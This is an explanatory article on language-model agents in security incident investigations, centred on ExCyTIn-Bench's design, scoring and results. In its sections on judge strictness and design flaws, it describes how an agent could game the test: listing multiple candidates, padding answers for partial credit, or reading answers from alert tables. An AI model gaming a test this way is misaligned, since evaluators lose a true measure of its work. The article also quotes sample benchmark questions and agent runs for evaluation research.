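# Language-model agents in security incident investigations: finding indicators of compromise and extracting evidence

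## Indicators of compromise, and how an agent searches for them

An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a piece of data, such as an internet address, a file's fingerprint or an account name, that suggests an intruder has broken into a computer system. After a suspected break-in, investigators search the records of the affected machines and networks for indicators, which they use to work out what the intruder did and how far the intruder got. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether language-model agents can do this work. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a database query, and reads the result before choosing the next one.

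### From the alert to a decision

An investigation usually begins with an alert, a warning that a detection product raises when activity matches a rule or looks unusual. In a large organisation, the alert goes to a security operations centre, the team that monitors for attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how these teams divide the work by seniority. Junior analysts triage alerts, deciding whether each one reflects an attack or can be dismissed. More experienced analysts investigate the alerts that look serious, and the most experienced search for intrusions on their own initiative. So many alerts arrive, and so many are harmless, that analysts have trouble picking out the real threats. This problem, known as alert fatigue, is one of the main reasons teams want automated help.

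When an alert looks serious, the analyst collects the surrounding records and notes the users, machines, addresses, files and processes in them. The analyst then pivots, which means using one finding, such as an account name, as the search term for the next query. That query may turn up a new address or file to pivot on next. The analyst then arranges the findings in a timeline. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tells investigators to establish the sequence of events and the machines or accounts involved in each. It also recommends looking for the same indicators on machines that nobody yet suspects, because a team that skips this may underestimate the incident and leave the intruder active elsewhere indefinitely.

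The team uses the timeline to decide on containment measures, such as cutting a machine off from the network or halting a program. Acting at once limits the damage but may end the chance to watch the intruder and learn what else is affected, while waiting gives the intruder time to reach more systems. After containment, the team has to remove any persistence mechanism, a change an intruder makes to keep access after a reboot or clean-up. If the team misses one, the intruder can get back in. If a finding is false, someone may lose the use of a healthy machine.

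### Why an indicator is only a lead

Nelson and colleagues define indicators as technical traces that "suggest" an attack is coming, is under way or may already have happened. For evidence, they use an older and broader definition, "grounds for belief or disbelief". A single log entry can be both. An indicator only has to give the investigator a reason to look further, whereas the evidence for a conclusion has to show what happened and make innocent explanations unlikely.

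How good a lead is depends partly on its type. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) gives examples including internet addresses, domain names, file hashes and the characteristic behaviour of attack tools. A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and for practical purposes it identifies only that file. An attacker can therefore defeat it with a trivial change to the file. An attacker's habits, such as how a group moves from one machine to the next, are much harder to change. They are also harder to detect reliably, because ordinary software and administrators sometimes behave in similar ways.

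Context matters just as much. Paine and colleagues write that a connection to a server known to control hijacked computers "may indicate a problem but does not guarantee it", since the server may itself be a hijacked machine that still does legitimate work. Cloud providers also reassign addresses, so an address an attacker once used may now belong to another customer. A remote administration tool is unremarkable when support staff use it in working hours, but more suspicious when someone in another department runs it at night. Two weak indicators of the same attack can justify more confidence together than either does alone, which is a large part of why investigators pivot. A list of suspicious addresses from an agent is useful, but it does not by itself show that there was a break-in.

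### Where the traces are

Logs are the most convenient source. Sign-in logs record who logged in, when and from which address, and email logs record senders, recipients and attachments. Process logs list the programs that ran on a machine, often with the program that started each one, and network logs show which machines connected to which addresses. Organisations commonly gather these logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which puts them into a common format for searching. A SIEM also raises alerts, and according to Habibzadeh and colleagues it relies mainly on fixed rules, thresholds and the signatures of known attacks. An attack that these don't cover may therefore leave many log entries without triggering an alert.

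Other traces take more effort to read. A packet capture records network traffic itself, and an investigator can sometimes recover a downloaded file from it, though encryption hides much of the content. A memory dump copies a computer's working memory at one moment, including running programs and open connections. It may be the only place to find certain indicators. Paine and colleagues point out, for example, that some malicious programs keep the address of their control server only in memory. A disk snapshot preserves a machine's files and settings, including many persistence mechanisms.

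Investigators describe what traces mean using the shared vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals (tactics) and methods (techniques). For instance, scanning a victim's network for open ports can come under the tactic of reconnaissance. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) labelled the questions in their test of language models with these tactics to see at which stages of an attack a model did well or badly. But a label is an interpretation, and attaching one to a script does not establish that an intruder ran it.

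### Thought, action, observation

The agent's loop usually follows a design called ReAct, short for "reason and act". Yao, Zhao and colleagues proposed it in *ReAct* (2022) for general problem-solving, not security. The model writes a thought, a line or two of reasoning about what it knows and what to try, and then an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, called the observation, and the cycle starts again.

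At step *t*, the model has a context *c*<sub>t</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>), the list of its observations and actions so far. It picks the next action according to a policy π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *c*<sub>t</sub>), which assigns each possible action a probability based on that context. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all text. A thought is an action drawn from *L*. It is added to the context, where later choices can build on it, but it doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation.

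Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, using PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time. Adding thoughts to actions helped only slightly. On one set of questions, the model got 27.4% right with both and 25.7% with actions alone. Yao and colleagues also read a sample of the failures by hand. When the model reasoned without looking anything up, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of its failures, compared with none with ReAct. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. In another 23%, a search had returned nothing useful.

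PaLM was far weaker than the models of 2026, so these percentages don't show how often a current agent fails. But empty searches are also a problem in logs, and may well be a worse one there. An empty result can mean that the event never happened, or that the agent misspelled a column name, searched the wrong hour, or looked in a log that the organisation never kept.

What the agent can do depends on its tools. Some tests give it a database to query, usually in SQL. The agent may first have to discover the schema, meaning the names of the tables and columns and the kind of data each holds. Other tests provide a command line. The agent that Jajodia and colleagues built opens a command line in an isolated environment and runs forensic programs there, such as Tshark for packet captures and Volatility for memory dumps. It can install other programs as needed, and it can give up on a question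 and go to the next.

An agent can search only for so long. A test normally sets a maximum number of steps; in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, for example, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 25 in their main comparison, with at most 15 rows returned from each query. A model can also take in only so much text at once (its context limit), and a forensic program may print far more than that. Jajodia and colleagues dealt with this by splitting any output above a set length, for instance 64,000 tokens (fragments of words), into segments. A model summarises the first segment, then updates the summary with each further segment, and the agent sees only the final version. This lets the agent continue, but if the summary leaves out the one address that mattered, the agent has no reason to go back for it. Among the older models in their study, context limits prevented GPT-4o from completing 11 of 25 scenarios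 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from completing seven.

### A small worked case

Take a fictional haulage firm. At 09:12 on a Tuesday its SIEM raises an alert: somebody has logged in remotely to an office computer, OPS-03, from 203.0.113.45, an address the firm has not seen before. The agent's opening thought is that the address might lead to an account, and its action is a query:

`SELECT * FROM signin_log WHERE address = '203.0.113.45'`

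The observation is a single successful sign-in to the account of a clerk named Ortega. This is only a lead, because Ortega may be travelling. The agent pivots to the account and searches the email log for everything sent from it after 09:12. It finds one message, sent at 09:31 to a colleague named Lind, with a spreadsheet attached. Next it searches the process log for the spreadsheet's file name and finds that a second computer, FIN-07, opened the file at 09:40, and the spreadsheet program immediately started a script. The agent then searches the network log and finds that FIN-07 connected to 203.0.113.45 at 09:41.

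The alert concerned only OPS-03. An analyst who stopped there and reset Ortega's password would have left FIN-07 under the intruder's control. Most of these records could be innocent on their own, since people do work from hotels and send spreadsheets to colleagues. The connection from FIN-07 back to the original address, a minute after the script started, makes an innocent explanation hard to sustain. In ATT&CK, the message is internal spearphishing, a technique for lateral movement, or spreading from one system to others. The four queries do not show how the intruder obtained Ortega's password or whether the script installed a persistence mechanism. A disk snapshot of FIN-07 would be a sensible place to look for such a mechanism.

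### Counting hits and false alarms

To score an agent, researchers need the ground truth, a record of what really happened. Suppose the firm's logs for that morning contain ten events, four of them from the attack, and a different, less careful agent reports five of the ten as malicious.

| Time | Event | Part of the attack? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | Ortega signs in at the office | No | No |
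| 09:12 | Sign-in to OPS-03 from 203.0.113.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 09:18 | A manager signs in from a hotel | No | Yes |
| 09:25 | A customer emails a genuine invoice | No | No |
| 09:31 | Ortega's account sends the spreadsheet | Yes | Yes |
| 09:35 | An administrator runs a maintenance script | No | Yes |
| 09:40 | The spreadsheet starts a script on FIN-07 | Yes | Yes |
| 09:41 | FIN-07 connects to 203.0.113.45 | Yes | No |
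| 09:50 | A program updates itself | No | No |
| 10:00 | The backup runs | No | No |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real attack events that the agent found. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of the events the agent reported that were real attack events, which is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the agent reported as attacks, which is 2 out of 6, or about 33%.

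An agent can easily do well on one of these measures by doing badly on another. If it reported all ten events, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be only 40% and its false positive rate would be 100%. Precision also depends on the proportion of attack events, which is tiny in real logs, so an agent with a low false positive rate can still overwhelm an analyst with false alarms. If the same four attack events were among 10,000 harmless ones, an agent with the same 75% recall and a false positive rate of 1% would report 3 attack events and 100 harmless ones, a precision of about 3%.

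### Set questions, triage and hunting

These measures do not apply equally well to every test, because researchers have set agents three rather different tasks.

In one kind of test, the agent answers a set question, such as which computer opened the attachment from Ortega's account. Marking is simple because there is usually one right answer. But the agent learns from the question that the account matters, that there was an attachment and that some computer opened it. Jajodia and colleagues noticed this problem in the training exercises they drew on. One question was "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?", which presupposes a scan. They reworded it to ask first whether there was any evidence of scanning. This is an improvement, though the agent still learns that port scans are worth checking for.

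In triage, the agent receives the alert on OPS-03 with some related records and decides whether it reflects an attack. A fair test needs many harmless alerts, since otherwise an agent could succeed by calling everything an attack. Because there are only two possible verdicts, some correct ones will be lucky guesses, so a correct verdict alone is not evidence that the agent understood the case.

Threat hunting means searching for an intrusion without an alert or question that points to it. A hunting agent at the haulage firm would get the logs and little else. It would have to choose which of perhaps thousands of sign-ins to query, and bad choices would quickly use up its limited steps. It would also have to decide when to stop without knowing how many attack events there were, or whether there were any.

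## 2025: from knowledge quizzes to a log database the agent must query

The first security tests for language models resembled written exams. In 2024, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues published CTIBench, a test of threat intelligence, meaning knowledge about attackers and their methods. Its main tasks, as listed in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), are tracing a published software flaw to the type of weakness behind it, predicting how severe the flaw is, picking out the ATT&CK techniques in a threat report, and naming the group or malware family behind an attack. According to *CTIConnect* (2025), models took the test closed-book, with only the question and what they had memorised in training to draw on.

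Other tests from that year had similar aims. *SECURE* (Bhusal and Alam, 2024) tested seven models on six sets of questions about industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as factories. SecBench was much larger, with 47,910 questions by its makers' count. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight security tests and classed more than 95% of SecBench's questions as tests of knowledge rather than analysis.

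*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), which Meta and the security company CrowdStrike published in September 2025, came closer to an analyst's work. It gave models 609 multiple-choice questions along with reports from a sandbox, an isolated computer that ran malicious programs and recorded what they did. Questions had up to ten options, and a model scored only if it chose all the correct ones and no others. Ten options allow 1,023 combinations, so blind guessing would almost never succeed. Models answered between 23% and 34% of these questions correctly, and between 43% and 53% of a second set about threat reports supplied as page images.

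Interpreting a sandbox report takes skill, but someone else has already gathered the evidence. In the haulage firm's case, the agent had to decide to look for Ortega's account in the email log, and then for the spreadsheet in the process log. None of these tests could show whether a model would make those choices, or what it would do when a query returned no results. Microsoft made a similar point when it announced ExCyTIn-Bench, contrasting it with tests of threat intelligence "trivia" and with CyberSOCEval's "static evidence".

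### The logs of Alpine Ski House

A team mostly from Microsoft published the first version of ExCyTIn-Bench in July 2025, and a later version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The data come from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. The company has its own Azure tenant, a dedicated directory of users, groups and applications in Microsoft's cloud. Demonstrators periodically simulate attacks on it, and the security products record logs and raise alerts as they would for a real customer.

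Wu and colleagues chose eight of these attacks, which lasted from 11 minutes to more than five days. In one, from June 2024, the intruder stole passwords from a computer's memory, spread to other machines, deleted backups and encrypted files for ransom. For each attack, they kept the logs from an hour before the first event to an hour after the last. The logs fill 57 tables (the paper gives 59 in one place), covering sign-ins, emails, running programs, cloud activity and more. The tables have between 8 and 139 columns, some of which contain nested fields.

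The researchers also compiled one continuous log covering all eight attacks and the time between them. It spans 44 days and has 14.3 million rows, about 18 gigabytes. No model could read all of that, so an agent has to query it. By default, though, each question comes with only the logs from its own attack.

Before releasing the data, the researchers replaced personal information, including internet addresses. They used the same substitute every time a given value appeared, so an agent that finds an address in one table can still search for it in another.

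The agent queries recorded logs in an ordinary MySQL database, although Microsoft's announcement calls them "live log tables". No new events arrive while the agent works, and the intruder cannot react to being discovered.

### Turning an attack into questions

To produce questions, Wu and colleagues modelled how analysts pivot from an alert to the entities it names (the users, machines, addresses, files and processes) and on to other alerts. They did this because the questions were generic when a language model read everything about an attack and wrote them. Some had no single right answer, and others asked about security knowledge that was not in the logs.

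They represent each attack as a graph *G* = (*U*, *V*, *E*), where *U* is the set of alerts, *V* is the set of entities, and *E* is the set of edges, each joining an alert to an entity named in it. Alerts connect to one another only through shared entities, such as accounts. The graph is easy to build because the alert table already lists the entities for each alert. Detection rules often raise the same alert repeatedly, so the researchers first remove the repeats. If the graph has separate pieces, they keep the larger one.

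Any two alerts, or one alert paired with itself, can then produce a question, so *n* alerts can produce up to *n*² questions. The eight attacks range from 16 possible questions (four alerts) to 4,624 (68 alerts), for a total of 7,542. For the test set, the researchers took about 70% of an attack's questions if it had fewer than 150, and at most 100 if it had more. After filtering, 589 questions remained.

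To see how a pair of alerts becomes a question, suppose the haulage firm's security products had raised four alerts that morning instead of one.

| Alert | Entities |
|---|---|
| 1. Remote sign-in from an unfamiliar address | 203.0.113.45, OPS-03, Ortega's account |
| 2. Suspicious internal email | Ortega's account, Lind's account, rates.xlsx |
| 3. Spreadsheet starts a script | rates.xlsx, FIN-07 |
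| 4. Script creates a scheduled task | FIN-07, the task SyncRates |

Suppose alert 1 is the start and alert 4 is the end. To give the question context, the software picks the two entities in the start alert that are farthest from the end alert, measured by the number of edges on the shortest route. Ortega's account is five edges from alert 4, while the computer OPS-03 and the address 203.0.113.45 are both seven edges away. The question will therefore mention the computer and the address, and the agent will have to find the account itself.

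The software chooses the answer in the same way, but measures distance from alert 1. SyncRates is seven edges away and FIN-07 is five, so the answer is SyncRates. A language model then receives both alerts and the chosen entities, with instructions to write a question that has one definite answer and does not give it away. According to SC Media's *Microsoft announces open-source benchmark for AI agent cybersecurity investigations*, this model was OpenAI's o1. For the haulage firm, it might write: "Someone signed in remotely to OPS-03 from 203.0.113.45. In the same incident, a script created a scheduled task. What is the task called?"

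Finally, the software finds the shortest path from the start alert to the answer:

alert 1 → Ortega's account → alert 2 → rates.xlsx → alert 3 → FIN-07 → alert 4 → SyncRates

A language model turns this path into a reference solution. In the examples that Wu and colleagues gave it, there is one step for each alert, so this solution would have four:

1. The sign-in from 203.0.113.45 used Ortega's account.
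2. Ortega's account sent rates.xlsx to Lind.
3. On FIN-07, rates.xlsx started a script.
4. The script created the task SyncRates.

The path has seven edges, and Wu and colleagues use this number as a measure of difficulty. The number is always odd, because a path starts at an alert and ends at an entity. Most questions in the test have shorter paths. In 413 of the 589, the path has three edges, which means that the start and end alerts share an entity and the agent can get from one to the other in a single pivot. In another 46, the answer is in the start alert itself. Only 31 questions have paths with seven edges, and one has a path with nine.

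### Full and partial credit

A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, the agent can still earn partial credit for reporting something from an earlier step of the reference solution. The step just before the last is worth 0.4, and each step further back is worth 0.4 times as much as the one after it. For a solution with *n* steps, a wrong answer earns

*R* = 0.4*m*<sub>n−1</sub> + 0.4²*m*<sub>n−2</sub> + … + 0.4<sup>n−1</sup>*m*<sub>1</sub>

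where *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the submitted answer contains the finding from step *i* and 0 if it does not. The haulage question would score as follows.

| Submitted answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| SyncRates | 1 |
| Wrong task, but mentions FIN-07 | 0.4 |
| Wrong task, but mentions rates.xlsx | 0.16 |
| Wrong task, but mentions Ortega's account | 0.064 |
| Wrong task, but mentions all three | 0.624 |

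However long the solution, partial credit never reaches two-thirds. (In one version of their pseudocode, Wu and colleagues start the credit at 1 instead of 0.4, which would make a near miss worth as much as a correct answer. The published scores fit 0.4. On the attack with 11 questions, for instance, one agent averaged 0.309, which is what three correct answers and one credit of 0.4 come to.)

Most of the test's questions leave little room for partial credit on this sliding scale. If a solution has one step per alert, a three-edge path gives two steps, so the only possible partial credit is 0.4. The 46 shortest questions have no earlier step to reward. Still, an average reward is not a percentage of correct answers. Wu and colleagues report that the best model in the ICML version averaged 0.606, some of which may be partial credit.

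Microsoft's announcement overstates what the rule does when it promises "step-by-step reward signals for each investigative action". The scorer looks for earlier findings in the submitted answer and ignores the agent's queries. An agent that traces the attack to FIN-07 but submits only the name of the wrong task gets nothing, while one that does the same work and mentions FIN-07 in its answer gets 0.4. An agent that runs out of steps before submitting also gets nothing, whatever it has found. *DiagChain* (2026) makes the related criticism that the newer investigation tests, as a group, still mainly score the end product, such as an answer or a report.

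### How strict is the judge?

By default, a second language model, called an LLM judge, grades the agent's answers. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o. An LLM judge can recognise that "the account is samuelf" and "samuelf" are the same answer, which a simple text comparison would miss, but it might also accept wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues checked 163 results by hand and found no disagreements with the judge, but the judge had graded only 132 of them because the agent had not submitted an answer in the other 31. If those 132 were a random sample, finding no errors would suggest a true error rate below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence, which is low enough for comparing models whose scores are far apart.

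But the check measured only whether the judge applied the marking standard as a person would, and the standard is lenient. An answer that listed two candidates passed. An agent that has narrowed the haulage question to two tasks can score 1 every time by naming both, while an agent that picks one at random will be right only half the time. Partial credit has the same weakness. Adding names to an answer can raise the score and never lowers it, so the reward is closer to recall than to precision.

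*CT0* (2026) reused the test with stricter marking. Its scorer uses no LLM judge and accepts only answers that match the reference text exactly, ignoring spaces and capitalization. By then the public test set had grown to 599 questions, 567 of which had answers in a format suited to exact matching. This method rejects answers that list two candidates, but it also rejects a correct answer wrapped in a sentence. The agent in *CT0* was also limited to six queries, so its results are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

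Marking rules can even change how models rank. Berriche and colleagues compared CTIBench with AthenaBench, a later test that includes similar tasks. For two pairs of matching tasks, the same ten models ranked quite differently on the two benchmarks. The audit attributed this largely to differences in marking, such as whether a test gave partial credit or accepted alternative names for the same thing.

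### Where the design falls short

The biggest weakness is that the questions and answers both come from alert tables that the agent can normally query. An agent working on the haulage question could skip Ortega, the spreadsheet and FIN-07, search the alerts for a scheduled task, and read off the name. Wu and colleagues measured how much the alert tables help by giving GPT-4o different parts of the database. Its average reward rose from 0.260 with all the tables to 0.459 with the alert tables alone.

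Removing the alert tables instead lowered the reward to 0.213. This setting is closer to an attack that the detection products have missed, and it is probably a harder test of an investigator. The result is also harder to interpret, because the raw logs may not contain an answer in the same form as the alert did, so some of the drop could come from questions that had become unanswerable. Even here, the wording of the questions gives the agent some information to start from.

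Many questions also state when the event happened. In one published example, the agent learns that somebody signed in from a particular anonymous address at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024, and has to identify the account involved in a suspicious change to an inbox rule. An agent with the exact second can ignore nearly all of a 44-day log. This probably explains why GPT-4o's average reward fell only slightly, from 0.260 with the separate logs to 0.248 with the full log, and Wu and colleagues offer the same explanation. The small drop is therefore poor evidence that agents can cope with a large log when they don't know where to look.

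A subtler problem is that some reference answers may be wrong. One of the sample questions that Wu and colleagues gave the question-writing model asks when a program was last launched on a certain server. The answer comes from an alert about one launch, and the question-writing step does not check the process log, which might record a later one. An agent that found a later launch in the log could then lose marks for a correct answer.

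The reference solution can also be longer than necessary, because the graph contains only alerts and their entities. The haulage firm's network log records a connection from FIN-07 to 203.0.113.45 a minute after the script started. That connection raised no alert, so it is not in the graph. An agent that searched the network log for the address would get from alert 1 to FIN-07 in one query, without looking at Ortega's email.

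Something like this may be happening in the real test. Averaged across models, the reward falls from 0.347 for one-edge paths to 0.249 for three and 0.237 for five, as expected if longer paths are harder, but then rises to 0.328 for seven. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the longest paths have easier routes that the graph does not show, though they caution that there are few seven-edge questions. An unusually easy mix of attacks does not seem to explain the rise, because the 31 questions would have averaged only about 0.25 if each had scored the average for its own attack. The scoring rule could contribute, since a four-step solution offers up to 0.624 in partial credit and a two-step solution only 0.4. Either way, the number of edges is a poor guide to how much investigation a question requires.

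The range of cases is also narrow. The 589 questions cover only eight attacks, all on one simulated company, Alpine Ski House. Questions about the same attack share alerts and entities, so an agent that happens to handle one attack well can gain on dozens of questions at once. Every question also starts from an alert that belongs to an attack, so the agent never has to consider whether the alert is a false alarm. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that ExCyTIn-Bench scores answers to questions, not triage decisions.

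## 2025: how agents explore unfamiliar tables

An agent on ExCyTIn-Bench receives a question and access to a database, but no description of its contents. Wu and colleagues estimate that the database's 57 tables have about 1,700 columns in total. They left the schema out of the prompt because describing every column would make the prompt extremely long, which they considered inefficient even for models that could read it all. They also consider schema discovery a real part of the job, since analysts may start an investigation by running exploratory queries and browsing documentation.

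ExCyTIn-Bench involves many more tables than ordinary tests of query writing. It averages 45 tables per attack, compared with 3.5 per database in Spider, a standard test of whether models can turn a question into SQL.

An agent can discover the schema with ordinary database commands. `SHOW TABLES` lists the tables, and `DESCRIBE SigninLogs` lists the sign-in log's columns and their data types. The agent can also guess a column name. If the guess is wrong, the database returns an error that names the missing column, and the agent can then look up the right name. Each command or guess uses one turn, and the agent has 25 turns in the main comparison of models and 15 in most of the other experiments.

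### A run of sixteen steps

Wu and colleagues published a complete run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. In it, the agent works on the question about a sign-in from an anonymous address at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024 and a suspicious inbox rule. Inbox rules automatically sort, forward or delete incoming mail, and intruders use them to hide messages from the mailbox's owner. The agent has to find the account's security identifier (SID), a long code that Windows uses in place of a name.

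The agent lists the tables, then searches the sign-in log for the address and the exact time. The query fails because the agent guessed that the time column is named `Timestamp`. It looks up the columns, finds `TimeGenerated`, and corrects the query, which then runs but returns nothing. At step 5, the agent keeps the address but widens the time from one second to the whole day, and the query returns the sign-in, along with the user's ID.

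An agent that trusted the empty result would have concluded that there was no such sign-in. In the published run, a sign-in record printed under step 8, apparently by mistake, has the time 10:59:48, which is 99 seconds before the time in the question. If this is the record the agent found at step 5, the search for the exact time probably found nothing because the question used the alert's time instead of the sign-in's.

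The agent moves from the user's ID to the email logs. Its first query on the main email log fails, so it looks up the columns and searches again. It then looks up the columns of a second email log, which covers what happens to messages after delivery, and gets the ID of a message sent to the user. It searches a table of alert evidence for this message and finds an alert ID. One alert table has no entry under that ID, but another describes the alert. The agent then looks up the columns of the evidence table, retrieves the SIDs attached to the alert, and submits one that appears several times.

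The SID is correct, but the agent had little evidence for it. The alert it found concerns a click on a potentially malicious link, and the agent never looked at any record of an inbox rule. The user may well have clicked the link and given away a password, which the intruder then used to sign in to the same account and create the rule, but the agent did not check this. If the intruder had changed the rule in somebody else's mailbox, the same 16 steps would have produced a wrong answer. The database includes a log of Office activity, where an analyst would normally look for a new inbox rule.

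The reference solution does not require this check either. Its two steps are to find the user's ID and then use it to find the SID. The scorer therefore gives full marks whether or not the agent has connected the account to the rule.

A second published run has a more serious gap in its evidence. The agent has to name the account behind a suspicious command on a particular computer. It finds several alerts about suspicious commands but gets no results when it restricts the search to that computer. It then drops the computer from the query and submits the account name that comes up. Widening the time range in the first run was reasonable because the address still tied the result to the question, but here the agent discarded the only condition that made an alert relevant. Wu and colleagues nevertheless used this run as a worked example for other agents to imitate.

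Exploration took up much of the 16-step run. The agent spent five steps looking up tables and columns, and four more on queries, two of which failed and two of which returned nothing. It retrieved records in six steps and submitted its answer in the last. Under the 15-turn limit of the later experiments, it would have run out of turns just before submitting and scored zero.

### Errors, empty results and early answers

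Wu and colleagues compared models' scores with how often their queries failed with an error, ran but returned nothing, or returned rows. Across models, the share of queries that returned rows had a correlation of 0.86 with average reward, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They conclude that the main difficulty is learning enough about the database to write valid queries.

More surprisingly, models with higher rewards also tended to get more empty results. This is probably because weaker models made more errors. A query has to use the right column names before it can run and find nothing, so an empty result is a sign of some competence, even though it doesn't bring the agent closer to the answer. Fixing a weak model's queries would not necessarily raise its score to a strong model's, because stronger models are probably also better at deciding what to search for.

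Small models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano submitted answers more often than stronger models but were usually wrong, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. OpenAI's o4-mini did much better even though it submitted relatively rarely. The scoring rule doesn't penalize wrong answers or give credit for withholding one, so an agent on its last turn should always submit its best guess. In a real investigation, reporting that the evidence is insufficient may be better than naming the wrong employee.

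Average reward rose steeply between 5 and 15 turns and levelled off between 15 and 25. The reward for o4-mini rose most steeply, from about 0.07 to 0.37. GPT-4o started at around the same level but reached only about 0.3, and smaller models gained less. The early gains are not surprising, because five turns are hardly enough to find the right tables. The levelling off suggests that more turns usually don't help an agent that is still lost after 15.

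Newer models show a similar pattern on other data. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents on Boss of the SOC, a public competition in which players search logs in Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Its 31 scored questions cover a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. The strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls per question. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, earning 93.9% of the points with an average of six or seven calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.0% with an average of about 48. Raising DeepSeek's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt added 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Kassianik and colleagues think extra calls often come after the agent has missed the relevant field.

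Some of these searches may be short mainly because the models had memorized the data, which Splunk published in 2017. For 23 of the questions, agents also received the answers to earlier questions as context. With that context but no tools, Opus 4.8 earned 74.8% of the points. Claude Fable 5's results are better evidence of efficient searching, because it earned 19.9% without tools and 88.4% with them, averaging about three calls per attempt.

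### Scores at the end of 2025

The table shows average rewards for selected models on ExCyTIn-Bench. The GPT-5 figure comes from Microsoft's October 2025 announcement, and the others come from the ICML version of the paper.

| Model | Released | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.338 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.368 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.456 |
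| GPT-5, high reasoning | August 2025 | 0.562 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | November 2025 | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.606 |

The best score roughly doubled between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. Models that reason at length before acting account for much of the rise, and Microsoft reports that GPT-5's performance fell by nearly 19% at lower reasoning settings. Even occasional reasoning seems to help a little, though this depends on which model does it. When Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o but gave every fifth step to o1, a stronger and more expensive reasoning model, the average reward was 0.323. With the smaller o1-mini, it was 0.279, slightly worse than GPT-4o alone.

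Averages hide large differences between attacks. Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on an email account takeover but only 0.491 on an intrusion that began with a phishing link and went on to compromise the company's domain, the system that controls its accounts and computers. No model scored above 0.506 on that intrusion.

These results are for models from late 2025, and both leading developers have since released stronger ones. Scores for newer models will need more careful reading. Wu and colleagues argued that the benchmark was too new to have leaked into training data, but the questions have been public since 2025, so that argument gets weaker with each new model. The Boss of the SOC results show how much a model can sometimes answer without reading any logs.

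### With and without alerts

Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with and without the alert tables, both on the logs of one attack at a time and on the continuous 44-day log, with a limit of 15 turns.

| Tables available | Logs of one attack | Full 44-day log |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

The questions come from the alerts, but that explains only part of the high scores in the third row, since GPT-4o had access to the same alerts in the first row and scored far lower. The difference is that in the third row it could search only the database's five tables of alerts and incidents, so it had much less to explore.

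Telling the agent to start with the alerts helped only slightly. Wu and colleagues gave it a longer prompt that explained how alerts form an incident and advised it to read the incident and alert tables first, then follow shared entities into the other logs. GPT-4o's reward rose only from 0.260 to 0.273, apparently because the agent still got lost in the raw logs.

GPT-4o's reward also fell when it moved from one attack to the full log. The drop was about 5% with both kinds of table, but 14% with raw logs only. With alerts only, it was 17%, probably because the agent now had to pick out the right alert from those of eight attacks.

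Removing the alerts lowered GPT-4o's reward by 18% on single attacks and by 26% on the full log, even though the questions still contained clues from alerts. The results therefore give more support for using such an agent to investigate what other products have flagged than for relying on it to catch what they miss. Stronger models may depend less on alerts, but Wu and colleagues made this comparison only with GPT-4o.

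Microsoft has since released CTI-REALM, a benchmark that builds on work such as ExCyTIn-Bench and tests agents on detection engineering, which means writing the rules that raise alerts.

### Advice, examples and second attempts

Besides the prompt with advice about alerts, Wu and colleagues tried several ways to improve the same model's results. In one, they added three worked examples from training questions. They call this ReAct, although the basic agent also alternates between thoughts and actions. They also tried Expel, a method published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, which uses a model to extract general rules from earlier runs and adds them to the prompt with examples similar to the current question. Under one rule for this test, the agent should search by identifiers such as an alert or process ID before turning to broader tables.

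The remaining methods allow up to three attempts. Best-of-N keeps the attempt with the highest reward. Reflection also has the agent criticise a failed attempt and write down a lesson before trying again.

| Method | Attempts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1 | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
| Advice about alerts | 1 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| Worked examples | 1 | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
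| Expel | 1 | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.265 |
| Advice, best-of-N | up to 3 | 0.473 | 0.418 | 0.382 |
| Advice, reflection | up to 3 | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.394 |
| Examples, best-of-N | up to 3 | 0.563 | 0.423 | 0.378 |
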